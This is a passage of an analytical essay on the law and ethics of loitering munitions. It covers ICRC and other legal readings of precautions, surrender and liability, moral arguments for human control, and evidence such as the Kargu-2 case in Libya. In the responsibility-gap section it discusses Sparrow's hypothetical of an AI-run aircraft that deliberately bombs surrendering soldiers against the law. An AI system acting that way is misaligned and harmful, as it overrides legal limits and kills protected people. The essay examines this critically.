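| Detecting objects in the area | Machine, by radar signals | Machine, by camera |
| Judging whether an object matches | Machine, against known signals | Machine, against learned visual features |
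| Choosing among several matches | Not part of the mission as described | Machine, by criteria that people set |
| Individuation | Machine, at the moment it attacks | Machine, which must also track the object until impact |

In both missions, people complete the legal characterisation of the category before launch, and the machine does at least part of the rest. The important difference is what the machine recognises. The Harpy looks for a hostile radar signal, which defines its category of target. The bomb's software looks for visual features that usually go with a self-propelled gun, and a burnt-out gun may still have most of them. Sari adds that if the software keeps adjusting its own target profiles, it begins to make legal characterisations instead of applying them.

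This comparison makes the Harpy look a little better than it is. The radar signal it homes in on helps identify the radar but can't show who is standing beside it, so the mission handles verification much better than civilian harm. A small munition that uses a camera to hunt trucks is closer to the SPICE-250 mission, probably with a worse picture.

### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Because an autonomous weapon strikes without further human action, the ICRC concludes that people must make the legal assessments before they activate it. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and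 compares this with the rules on mines, several of which apply from when someone lays the mine.

The user must therefore be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period of use, allowing for changes a reasonable person could foresee. That rules out the half-hour search over farmland if a grain lorry could set the munition off. In a similar example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

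Weighing harm against advantage in advance is even harder. The ICRC accepts that if several loitering munitions attack radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, the user may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole assault. If the munitions were searching for unrelated trucks, the user would have to justify each possible strike separately.

Few missions could pass such a test without strict limits on target types, area, duration and the presence of civilians. In a working paper for the Geneva session that opened on 31 August, the ICRC (2026) asked governments to include a rule in any future treaty that limits targets to objects that are military by nature.

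The ICRC thinks the user's duties continue after activation. Information must stay current up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and instructions given beforehand are not enough on their own. Users must be able to watch an autonomous weapon and switch it off, or the weapon must have a reliable way to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC also says attackers can't excuse the lack of a precaution on the grounds that their weapon was too fast for anyone to step in, if they could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed it.

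Sari objects that the position undermines itself. If only people may make the legal determinations, and they cannot make one of those determinations until the machine has found an object, then nobody could ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion. The ICRC doesn't, so Sari thinks the ICRC should drop the claim that people can never delegate a legal assessment.

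The ICRC could reply with a case in which people check every possible target before launch. Suppose three enemy launchers stand in an empty desert, a reconnaissance crew has watched all of them, and nothing else in the area could trigger the munition. The officer who launches it doesn't know which launcher it will hit but has checked each one. People have done all the verification, and the machine only chooses among lawful targets. This reply works if the possible targets are few enough to list. It doesn't cover a Harpy looking for radars that nobody has located, because the machine then has to do the last part of the check.

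### Delegation within limits

Sari reads existing law as allowing machines to do some of this work. Article 57 places the duty on people but does not specify what instruments they may use to fulfil it. Several other lawyers agree. William Boothby considers the text neutral about whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, provided they set the conditions for it and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

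Damian Copeland disagrees at least in part, because rules that use words such as "recognise" and "doubt" seem to assume a human mind. Sari answers that software satisfies the presumption in favour of civilians if it does not attack when its confidence is below a set level. This answer is only partly convincing, because a confidence score measures how well an object fits a stored pattern, while a person's doubt often comes from something outside that pattern, such as a child's bicycle strapped to the side of a truck.

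The permission also has limits. Sari holds that if a person can feasibly do the check, and would do it better than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement. The machine may do all four parts only if it verifies targets well enough and the disadvantage of waiting for a person clearly outweighs the protection gained.

This test is stricter than it looks for small loitering munitions, because one that can circle for 15 minutes can nearly always wait 20 seconds while someone looks at the screen. So while the video link works, even Sari's reading will usually require a human check. The case for delegating the check to software is stronger when the link is down, but that software probably can't tell an army truck from a farmer's.

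### People approach the marked truck

Both readings give the same result for the marked truck. People have done all four parts of the verification, and the weapon isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition. But if the munition loses track of the truck, the confirmation no longer holds, and someone must identify the right truck again or break off the attack.

If civilians approach the truck, it is still a military objective, but the expected civilian harm increases. The operator must abort if that harm has become excessive and there is still time. Article 57 does not require the operator to stop the strike if a family comes into view too late for an abort to work.

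It does demand foresight. The commander has to consider the harm that is likely at impact, and people can come a good deal closer during a 12-second dive:

12 seconds × 1.5 metres per second = 18 metres for someone walking

12 seconds × 5 metres per second = 60 metres for a cyclist

Harm to a cyclist who is 60 metres up the road and riding towards the truck is part of the expected harm before the dive begins. An operator who starts the dive anyway, hoping to abort later, delays the decision until there may be no time to make it. The duty to choose means with care also covers how the munition is set up. If the army can set it either to break off or to continue when the link fails, and the road is busy, that duty probably requires the army to set it to break off, even though some strikes will fail.

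### A soldier surrenders during the final approach

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 prohibits attacks on anyone "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. That includes a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. A soldier who simply runs from a munition is still a lawful target.

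Surrender is often hard to recognise. The ICRC says there is no single agreed sign. France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. The Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* adds that an offer of surrender counts only if the enemy can feasibly accept it. Ukraine has used drones to accept the surrender of Russian soldiers, which weakens the case an army might make that nobody can accept a surrender through a munition five kilometres from its operator. Even if nobody can collect the surrendering soldier, an operator who can abort the strike can refrain from killing him.

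Suppose an operator dives a munition at a soldier in a trench, and the soldier raises both hands 7 seconds before impact. The operator must abort. If the soldier raises them 3 seconds before impact, the operator can see the surrender but can't abort in time, and has probably broken no rule. The law is less clear if the target is a truck and its driver surrenders beside it. Article 57 requires weighing only harm to civilians, though lawyers dispute whether harm to surrendered or wounded soldiers counts as well. If the munition can circle and try again, there is little reason to rely on the view that only civilians count.

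The problem is much worse without an operator. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) records the common objection that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle signs that someone is surrendering or unconscious. Bode and Watts found that 14 of the 24 loitering munitions they examined had target profiles for people, and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers say, however, that an operator must approve each strike. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because nobody can foresee when activating the weapon who will have surrendered by the time it strikes. An army that used such weapons in swarms might also break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

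On Sari's reading, the duty to verify still applies when the munition reaches the soldier. A munition that can't recognise raised hands can't complete the check, so it must hand the decision to a person or break off the attack. Sari's and the ICRC's readings therefore lead to the same result for today's small munitions. If software came to recognise surrender more reliably than a tired operator with a blurred picture, Sari could accept the machine's check, but the ICRC would still object.

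The better view is that whether an army "should" have recognised a surrender depends partly on what it could have seen with a weapon it had available. Otherwise, an army could benefit from not looking, by claiming that nobody "should" have recognised the surrender because nobody was watching. This view fits the ICRC's position that the choice of weapon does not excuse a missing precaution.

### A lorry stops being a target

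According to the ICRC, a civilian vehicle used to take soldiers to the front is a military objective only while that use lasts. Suppose soldiers requisition a baker's lorry for this purpose. At 14:00 a reconnaissance crew sees them climb in, and a commander sends a munition with a stored image of the lorry to wait farther along the road. At 14:10 the soldiers get out. At 14:20 the baker drives home past the munition, which matches the lorry to the stored image and destroys it.

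The software has correctly identified the lorry that the commander chose, but the judgement that it is a lawful target is ten minutes out of date. A sharper camera or better recognition would only have made the identification more certain. The Harpy can break off when a radar goes silent, but a lorry that has dropped off its passengers may look the same from above.

The ICRC therefore holds that an autonomous weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Because a person picked this lorry, the munition may not count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition, but the rule that information must stay current applies either way. Sari reaches much the same conclusion from national manuals. Under the British manual, a headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere, so planners must keep reviewing their target lists. Denmark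 and Norway state that a target must still be verified even if it is on an approved list.

The readings differ more on when the breach occurs. If the commander could foresee at 14:00 that the soldiers might get out, and had no way of checking or stopping the munition, the launch is unlawful under the ICRC's approach. Under Sari's approach, the launch could be lawful if the plan included another look before the strike, and the breach would occur when the munition struck without one. Under either approach, the commander can have someone look at the lorry again or set the mission to expire before the soldiers are likely to get out.

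### Who is liable when the strike goes wrong

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a soldier meant harm. But there has to be a violation, and Article 57 mostly requires attackers to do what is feasible. If everyone took every feasible precaution and a munition still failed in a way that no test could have revealed, the state may owe the victims nothing under the Protocol. Victims also rarely have a court where they can bring their own claims.

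Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Protocol, it is a grave breach to wilfully attack civilians, to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive, or to attack a person known to be out of the fight, if death or serious injury follows. Failing to take a precaution required by Article 57 is neither a grave breach nor a separate war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). An operator who glances away for two seconds and fails to notice a cyclist has been careless at most. Such carelessness may be dealt with through military discipline or national law, but almost certainly not by an international court.

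Courts differ on recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. The ICC's general rule is stricter. The accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have generally held that awareness of a mere risk is not enough. (The United States, Israel, Turkey and Russia have not joined the ICC, but it can try their soldiers for crimes on a member's territory.)

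Operators are therefore most exposed to liability when the video shows what they knew. An operator who sees raised hands with 7 seconds left and continues the dive has knowingly attacked a protected person, but one who honestly mistakes a hoe for a rifle lacks that knowledge. In Radovan Karadžić's appeal, the tribunal's successor court asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, with the information then available, that the object was being used for military purposes. Sari cites the case to show that the test concerns the particular object. The test would also help an operator whose picture was misleading.

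A commander who orders an unlawful strike is liable for the order. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were committing crimes, and failed to do what they could to stop them. This rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If its software selects a school bus and nobody intended that, the commander had no crime to prevent. A prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own decision to launch.

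Suppose, for illustration, that trials show one in ten of the vehicles a munition strikes in mixed traffic to be civilian. An officer who launches one munition takes a 10 per cent risk. For an officer who launches 50, if the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 per cent

The single launch might be reckless, but it would be hard to prosecute at the ICC. The officer who launches 50 munitions knows that some will almost certainly hit civilians. A court would still have to decide whether to consider the launches together, and whether accepting an error rate amounts to directing an attack against civilians. International judges have sometimes inferred from indiscriminate fire that civilians were the real target, so the officer could not count on an acquittal.

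If the reconnaissance crew radioed at 14:10 that the soldiers had got out of the baker's lorry, the person most responsible might be whoever received the report and could have called off the munition. If the crew had already flown home, there may be nobody to convict, even though the commander should have arranged for someone to keep watching.

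## Moral arguments for keeping a person in control

If a loitering munition destroys a baker's lorry, a court may find nobody to convict. Some philosophers think a death for which nobody is responsible counts against the weapon itself, whatever the law says. Others argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, or doubt that a machine can show mercy. Critics have a serious reply to each argument, and small munitions are a test of both sides.

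### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. The argument runs as follows:

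1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for a machine that makes its own choices.
3. The commander who sent it cannot either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. So armies may not use such machines.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who killed them and why. The premise allows for freak accidents, since it rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are among these weapons.

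The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander's orders influence the machine's choice but don't determine it. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we can punish it, and punishment would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to blame. An army could punish the commander anyway, but that would be unjust.

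Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison to deny the third premise. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that giving a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it is negligent, and that whoever sends out an almost competent machine is negligent in the same way.

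Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap in responsibility, which they illustrate with a bridge. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame. A weapon could likewise meet a properly set standard of reliability and still, rarely, kill a civilian. Simpson and Müller think such a death can be tragic without being anyone's fault, so they also reject any version of the first premise under which someone must be to blame for every death.

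Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept the first premise but dispute the third in a different way. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Punishing that person would be less unfair because they agreed to it, but the victim's family still wouldn't learn why the weapon selected him.

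The reply that whoever deploys the weapon is responsible seems right for small munitions. Sparrow exempted the autonomous weapons of 2007 from his argument, and these were more like artillery that sometimes lands off target. Software that compares a shape with a stored profile has no aims, and an officer who sends it to search farmland has chosen to take the risk.

In practice there may be too many people to blame. The designer, the tester, the purchaser, the commander and the operator may each have contributed a little, and each can point to the others. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) mentions that states might remedy this by naming the responsible person before each use, fitting recording devices, and reviewing the footage whenever the weapon kills anyone.

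### Blaming the operator

An army can easily fill the responsibility gap by putting someone in front of a screen. If a munition then hits a school bus, the person who pressed the button can be blamed. Writers on automation call such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the people who designed and bought the system. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands full control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has the wheel but is never really in control, because there is no time to understand the situation.

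Heyns similarly argues that a supervisor who can formally override a weapon is still out of the loop if the machine decides far faster than a person can think, using information the supervisor can't see. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, adds that an ill-informed person who has to approve a stream of targets in a hurry "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro places the fault earlier, with anyone who designs a system that makes such decisions likely.

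A rule that requires only nominal approval can weaken accountability more than having no operator at all. With no operator, investigators have to ask who drew the search area and who accepted the software. If there is an operator, they may stop at that person's name. They should ask whether a competent, attentive person in the same seat could have prevented the death. For an operator who was watching ten diving munitions in turn, the answer is probably no, and the blame belongs to whoever gave one person ten munitions. An operator who had 20 seconds and a clear picture of a bus doesn't have that excuse.

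The case of the marked truck is harder. Suppose the radio link drops 8 seconds before impact, the munition is set to continue, and it kills a passer-by who walked up after the picture froze. Devitt lists the usual conditions for blame: the person must have had the knowledge and ability to make the decision, and must have been able to foresee its consequences. After the link dropped, the operator had no ability to do anything. So the moral question is about what people did before that:

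- If the road was empty, the operator had checked the approaches and the link had been reliable all day, the operator carries little or no blame. There may be nobody to blame at all.
- If people had been crossing the road all morning and the operator knew that the munition would continue without a link, the operator shares the blame with the commander who approved the strike.
- If the commander chose that setting without telling the operator, most of the blame moves to the commander.
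- If the army had ordered munitions that break off and the maker delivered ones that don't, the maker is the first to answer for it.

In each of these cases a person, not the munition, chose whom or what to attack, and circumstances then changed, so Sparrow's gap doesn't arise. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* observes that for most of history people have regarded such deaths as "terrible but not immoral", provided that whoever fired did their best with what they knew. But unlike an archer, who couldn't make an arrow turn aside, a commander who could have set the munition to break off needs a reason for not doing so. Even where nobody is to blame, the army can acknowledge the death. Heyns notes that some states in the international force in Afghanistan made amends for civilian deaths without any recognised breach of the law.

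### Death by algorithm

Suppose that somebody can always answer for the result. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, would still object. Heyns separates two questions: whether machines *can* choose targets as well as people, and whether they *should*. The second matters even if the answer to the first is yes. Put together from Heyns's two texts, the dignity argument has these steps:

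1. It is wrong to kill a person unless a human being has deliberated about it and accepted the cost of that life.
2. A machine can't deliberate in this sense, since it has no morality and cannot die.
3. When a weapon chooses whom to kill, no human being has deliberated about that person.
4. So the killing wrongs that person.

This protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and Heyns regards it as overriding. If the argument is right, it doesn't matter how many lives the machine saves on average.

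Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with the courts. A defendant has a right to due process, which includes having people consider whether a general rule fits the case. Even a program that made fewer mistakes than a judge in applying the rules would deny the defendant this consideration. Asaro argues that the law of war likewise requires people to consider the lives at stake, and infers a duty never to let a machine start a lethal attack without a human decision "in each and every case". The analogy is strained, because nobody on a battlefield gets a hearing, but it explains why Asaro regards the argument as more than a feeling of disgust.

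The obvious reply is that killing soldiers with a shell shows them no more respect than killing them with an autonomous weapon, because a gun crew firing at a trench five kilometres away knows nothing about the men in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

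The premise this denies depends on what counts as deliberation. If the gun crew's general decision to shell the trench is enough, then the officer who sends out a search munition has also deliberated, and the third premise is false. If it isn't enough, the first premise implies that most artillery fire is wrong, which few opponents of autonomous weapons want to accept.

Defenders have two answers. One is to accept that mines are objectionable too. Heyns counts the same concern among the reasons states banned anti-personnel mines, so a critic who points out that mines are equally disrespectful is agreeing with him. The other answer is that moral agents owe one another respect. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes this argument while conceding that a robot causes no worse a death than a soldier does. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*,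 also argues this way, asking attackers to acknowledge what makes their enemies legitimate targets. In Sparrow's view, when a machine selects the target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

The artillery reply defeats the strict version of the argument, in which each life needs its own decision, but not a weaker version. The gun crew believes that enemy soldiers are in that trench now and decides to attack them, whereas an officer who sends a munition to search 12 square kilometres for soldiers over the next half hour decides only what sort of person may die. This difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as the search area and time shrink. It is a moral reason for limiting search missions, but not for banning every weapon that makes the final selection of targets.

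Heyns confines this argument to force against people, so it applies most directly to munitions with target profiles for human beings and only weakly to attacks on an unoccupied radar. Having a human operator doesn't automatically satisfy it. Human Rights Watch complains that algorithms reduce people to data points, but a man may appear on a cheap thermal camera as a pale smudge a few pixels high, and an operator who attacks within two seconds has hardly deliberated about him either. Duty-based arguments therefore support especially strict readings of "meaningful human control", as *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* points out.

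### Mercy, fear and revenge

Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. *Normative Epistemology* retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not treat her as a target, but a machine programmed to attack lawful targets might have killed her, because she was arguably taking part in the fighting.

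The argument built on such cases has a simple form:

1. War sometimes calls for sparing people whom it would be lawful to kill.
2. Recognising those occasions takes compassion and an understanding of what people are doing and why.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So replacing people with machines removes a protection.

In his 2013 report, Heyns argues that engineers can at best design a machine to meet the minimum standard expected of soldiers, while a soldier can exceed it. In an army of machines, that minimum would be the best conduct anyone could hope for.

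The best-known reply comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines feel no panic, anger or desire for revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer to a person who may or may not be a combatant and wait to be fired on, while a frightened soldier might shoot at once. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids. Heyns concedes much of this, calling human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and adding that robots do not rape.

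Arkin doesn't dispute any of the premises above. He denies a further one that the argument needs to justify keeping people in control: that human mercy saves more people than human fear and anger kill. Nobody has the figures to settle that. But the operator of a loitering munition is not in the position of the frightened soldier in Arkin's example. As Asaro points out, remote control already takes people away from the immediate danger without automating the decision. An operator five kilometres away can, like a machine, wait without fear for a man to show what he is carrying, and loses only a munition by waiting too long. Distance doesn't remove the desire for revenge, however, and a pilot whose friends died that morning may be unwilling to spare anyone.

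A commander could program in only the kinds of mercy that somebody had thought of beforehand. An order never to attack children, for example, would have protected the girl if the software could recognise a child. Soldiers can also show restraint by refusing an unlawful order, whoever the target is. Heyns doubts that machines could tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, and a munition ordered to attack everyone in a village would presumably do so, even though it would feel no anger.

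*Crimes of Dispassion* questions whether removing emotion makes killing more humane. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse by wearing down moral limits. This is a fair warning against treating anger as the only source of cruelty. The warning also applies, to some extent, to an operator who approves forty strikes a day.

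### Watching until impact

Heyns describes a drone pilot as physically absent from the attack, and the user of an autonomous weapon as psychologically absent too. On that view, live video strengthens moral agency, because the operator sees a particular man and has to decide about him. If he drops his rifle or a child runs up to him, the operator has a reason to stop and can call off the attack.

Video may also weaken the moral argument for keeping a person in control. Distance tends to make killing easier, as Heyns notes, and a screen is a form of distance. The camera shows a man but not the conversation he has just had. Software may already have drawn a box around him, which can lead the operator to see a target before seeing a person. How operators behave in practice is an empirical question, but in principle the effect of video on the argument depends on what they can still do. While an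 abort command works, what the operator sees can be a reason to use it. In the last few seconds, when no command can turn the munition away, the operator can only watch. Seeing the man raise his hands then may cause lasting distress, but it does not increase the operator's control or blame.

### A more precise weapon with less human control

Some people defend autonomous weapons on the ground that they might kill fewer civilians. If a munition that chooses its own targets killed fewer bystanders than one with an operator, requiring an operator would lead to more civilian deaths. *Robots and Respect* argues that using autonomous weapons instead of soldiers is consistent with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible and the weapons can be expected to kill fewer civilians.

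A munition can be "precise" in two senses. It may land where it is aimed, which depends on guidance and is fully compatible with an operator's approval. It may also distinguish accurately between an army truck and a grain lorry. Only the second kind of precision could justify removing the operator, because landing within a metre of the target is no benefit if the target is the wrong lorry. Asaro argues that precision makes better conduct possible but does not guarantee it, since someone still has to choose the target well.

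Simpson and Müller give the most careful version of the argument. They compare the risk of unjust death that civilians face from an army of people, r₁, with the risk they face from an army that also uses autonomous weapons, r₂. They set two conditions:

- r₂ < r₁
- r₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible

Both conditions concern the civilians' own risk, and a smaller total number of deaths would not be enough. To show why, Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000:

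19 million ÷ 19 million + 1 million ÷ 100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths

The second policy saves more lives, but it does so by making one group five times less safe. An army would be doing the same if it protected its own soldiers by sending out munitions that put villagers at greater risk. Simpson and Müller think the villagers have no good complaint if their risk also falls, even though the soldiers gain more. They compare this with a dam that could burst but drowns fewer people than the floods it prevents would have.

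Whether r₂ is below r₁ is a question of fact, but a manufacturer's accuracy score isn't enough to settle it. The software has to be tested in conditions like those of the actual mission, because the mix of traffic greatly affects the result. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of army trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for army trucks, and the army sends enough munitions to strike everything the software recognises.

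| Vehicles on the road | Army trucks struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 army, 50 civilian | 45 | 1 | about 2% |
| 5 army, 95 civilian | 4.5 | 1.9 | about 30% |

The software is the same on both roads. A test on the first would tell a commander very little about the second.

The munition should also be compared with the same munition and software plus a person who can refuse the strike, since the army could usually add one. Comparing it with a frightened platoon or an old mortar makes it look good but leaves out that option. Asaro argues that any software good enough to replace an operator could advise one instead. Simpson and Müller's second condition also seems to require someone to look at the screen if that would lower the risk further. It would not lower the risk if operators mostly overruled the software when it was right, or if the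 safest moment passed while the munition waited for them, so both need to be measured. When the link is down and nobody can look, the alternative may be no strike at all, which endangers no bystanders on that road, though the ammunition in the truck may kill people elsewhere.

Finally, total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths per strike. If the new munition halves civilian deaths per strike but is so convenient that forces strike three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Heyns similarly worries that weapons which spare a government's own soldiers could make wars more frequent, so that total deaths rise even as each war becomes less deadly.

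If all these facts favoured the munition, the case for using it against army trucks would be strong, and defenders of the responsibility argument could accept that use as long as a commander answered for each launch. Heyns would still reject its use against people. He concludes in the 2017 article that states should not allow fully autonomous weapons even if they clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. That position is consistent, but it would expose some civilians to a higher risk of death so that a human decides whether to kill someone else.

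## How much control operators have in practice

Whether operators make strikes safer depends on what they see, decide and refuse in practice. Most of this happens out of public view, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies that sell the weapons.

### What the makers say

Bode and Watts's 2023 study is the fullest attempt to collect this material. It catalogues 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. Eight are Israeli, four are American, and the rest come from Turkey, Russia, China, Taiwan, Poland, South Korea, Australia and Britain. Bode and Watts chose munitions from established makers, newer makers and recent wars, and included a few that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because so little is known about its automation. The catalogue shows what makers offer rather than what a typical strike looks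 like, because each model counts once, whether it was cancelled or is launched every day.

Bode and Watts recorded which tasks each munition performs and which are left to a person. They drew on brochures, ministry press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts, preferring material from makers and ministries where possible. That keeps out some rumours but gives a lot of weight to the claims of people selling the weapons. According to a House of Lords report they quote, makers may play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down at the United Nations. Even an accurate brochure leaves out the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire.

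All 24 munitions appear to do at least some of their own navigation. Most makers say a person triggers the attack, and a majority of the munitions reportedly have an abort command. At least eight seem to carry software that recognises targets or objects, though Bode and Watts could not verify this. Some of the makers' claims are hard to reconcile. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says it strikes "operator-designated targets". DefendTex, an Australian maker, promises that its munitions will never attack without a person's authorisation. But the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

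One of three problems that Bode and Watts identify is uncertainty about when and where force will be used and how a person controls it. Operators of small munitions work close to the fighting, where they have little time and may find it hard to question a target that software proposes.

Another problem is that these weapons are used against people and in towns. Most of the 24 weapons have target profiles for people and are advertised for use in populated areas. Russian KUB and Lancet munitions have been found in populated parts of Ukraine.

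The remaining worry, that a munition with long range and endurance could strike anywhere within a wide area, seems the weakest of the three. Long range doesn't by itself make the user unsure where the weapon will hit. A Lancet can fly for 40 minutes, but an operator who watches its video and picks out one gun removes most of that uncertainty. The worry applies fully to search missions in which the munition needs no further approval to attack.

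Bode and Watts argue that decades of sensor-based targeting have already reduced the quality of human control. That may be true, but their catalogue doesn't establish it, because it has no measurements of how long operators looked at a target or how often they refused a strike. It does show that several armies seem to own munitions that could strike without approval, and outsiders have no way of knowing whether these munitions ever do. Bode and Watts acknowledge this limit and recommend that states publish more about human control, including how they train operators.

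In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 munitions, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. That January, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called munitions with no human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step", while a Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, said his side had not crossed that line "yet". By late 2025, however, some front-line pilots were relying on AI in their drones to hit their targets, and in 2026 Ukrainian officials attributed three civilian deaths to a Russian drone that had apparently chosen its own target.

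### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition attacked people on its own is older and much less certain. In March 2020, forces backing Libya's UN-supported government routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, a panel of independent experts reported to the UN Security Council that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage, which says the autonomous systems were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to their operator, a capability the panel called "fire, forget and find". The panel also reported that the retreating troops suffered "significant casualties" from continual harassment by the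 uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons.

These passages leave out nearly everything that matters for human control. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons hit the convoys. The panel attributed the casualties to the drones and munitions together, so it never stated outright that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without establishing that any of them selected a target during the retreat. Even a munition that keeps following a truck its operator has marked needs no data link in the final seconds, although the word "find" suggests a search.

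The claim spread about two months after the report came out. On 29 May 2021, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but few people would have read its headline as expressing doubt. National Public Radio followed on 1 June with a story that KPBS (2021) carried, and then the New York Times published one. The Times story, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, mentioned that the 548-page document covered the attack only briefly and that the United Nations had declined to comment. A week later, the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) still called it a "possible use", but the story that a robot had hunted down people was already well established.

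The maker, STM, denied it. Bode and Watts quote STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, as saying that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Güleryüz also said that the drone's software helped to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, so he denied autonomous attack but not automated recognition. Before the UN report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it described precision strikes as fully performed by the operator and dropped the word "autonomous" from the weapon's description. Bode and Watts think that the drone itself probably didn't change. If so, neither the old brochure nor the new one is good evidence of what happened near Tripoli.

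An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven, and STM's denial doesn't rule it out. Brookings also judged in 2021 that it was hard to say definitively whether a machine had made the decision to kill. The evidence is too weak to support the claim, often made by campaigners, that autonomous killing began with this case.

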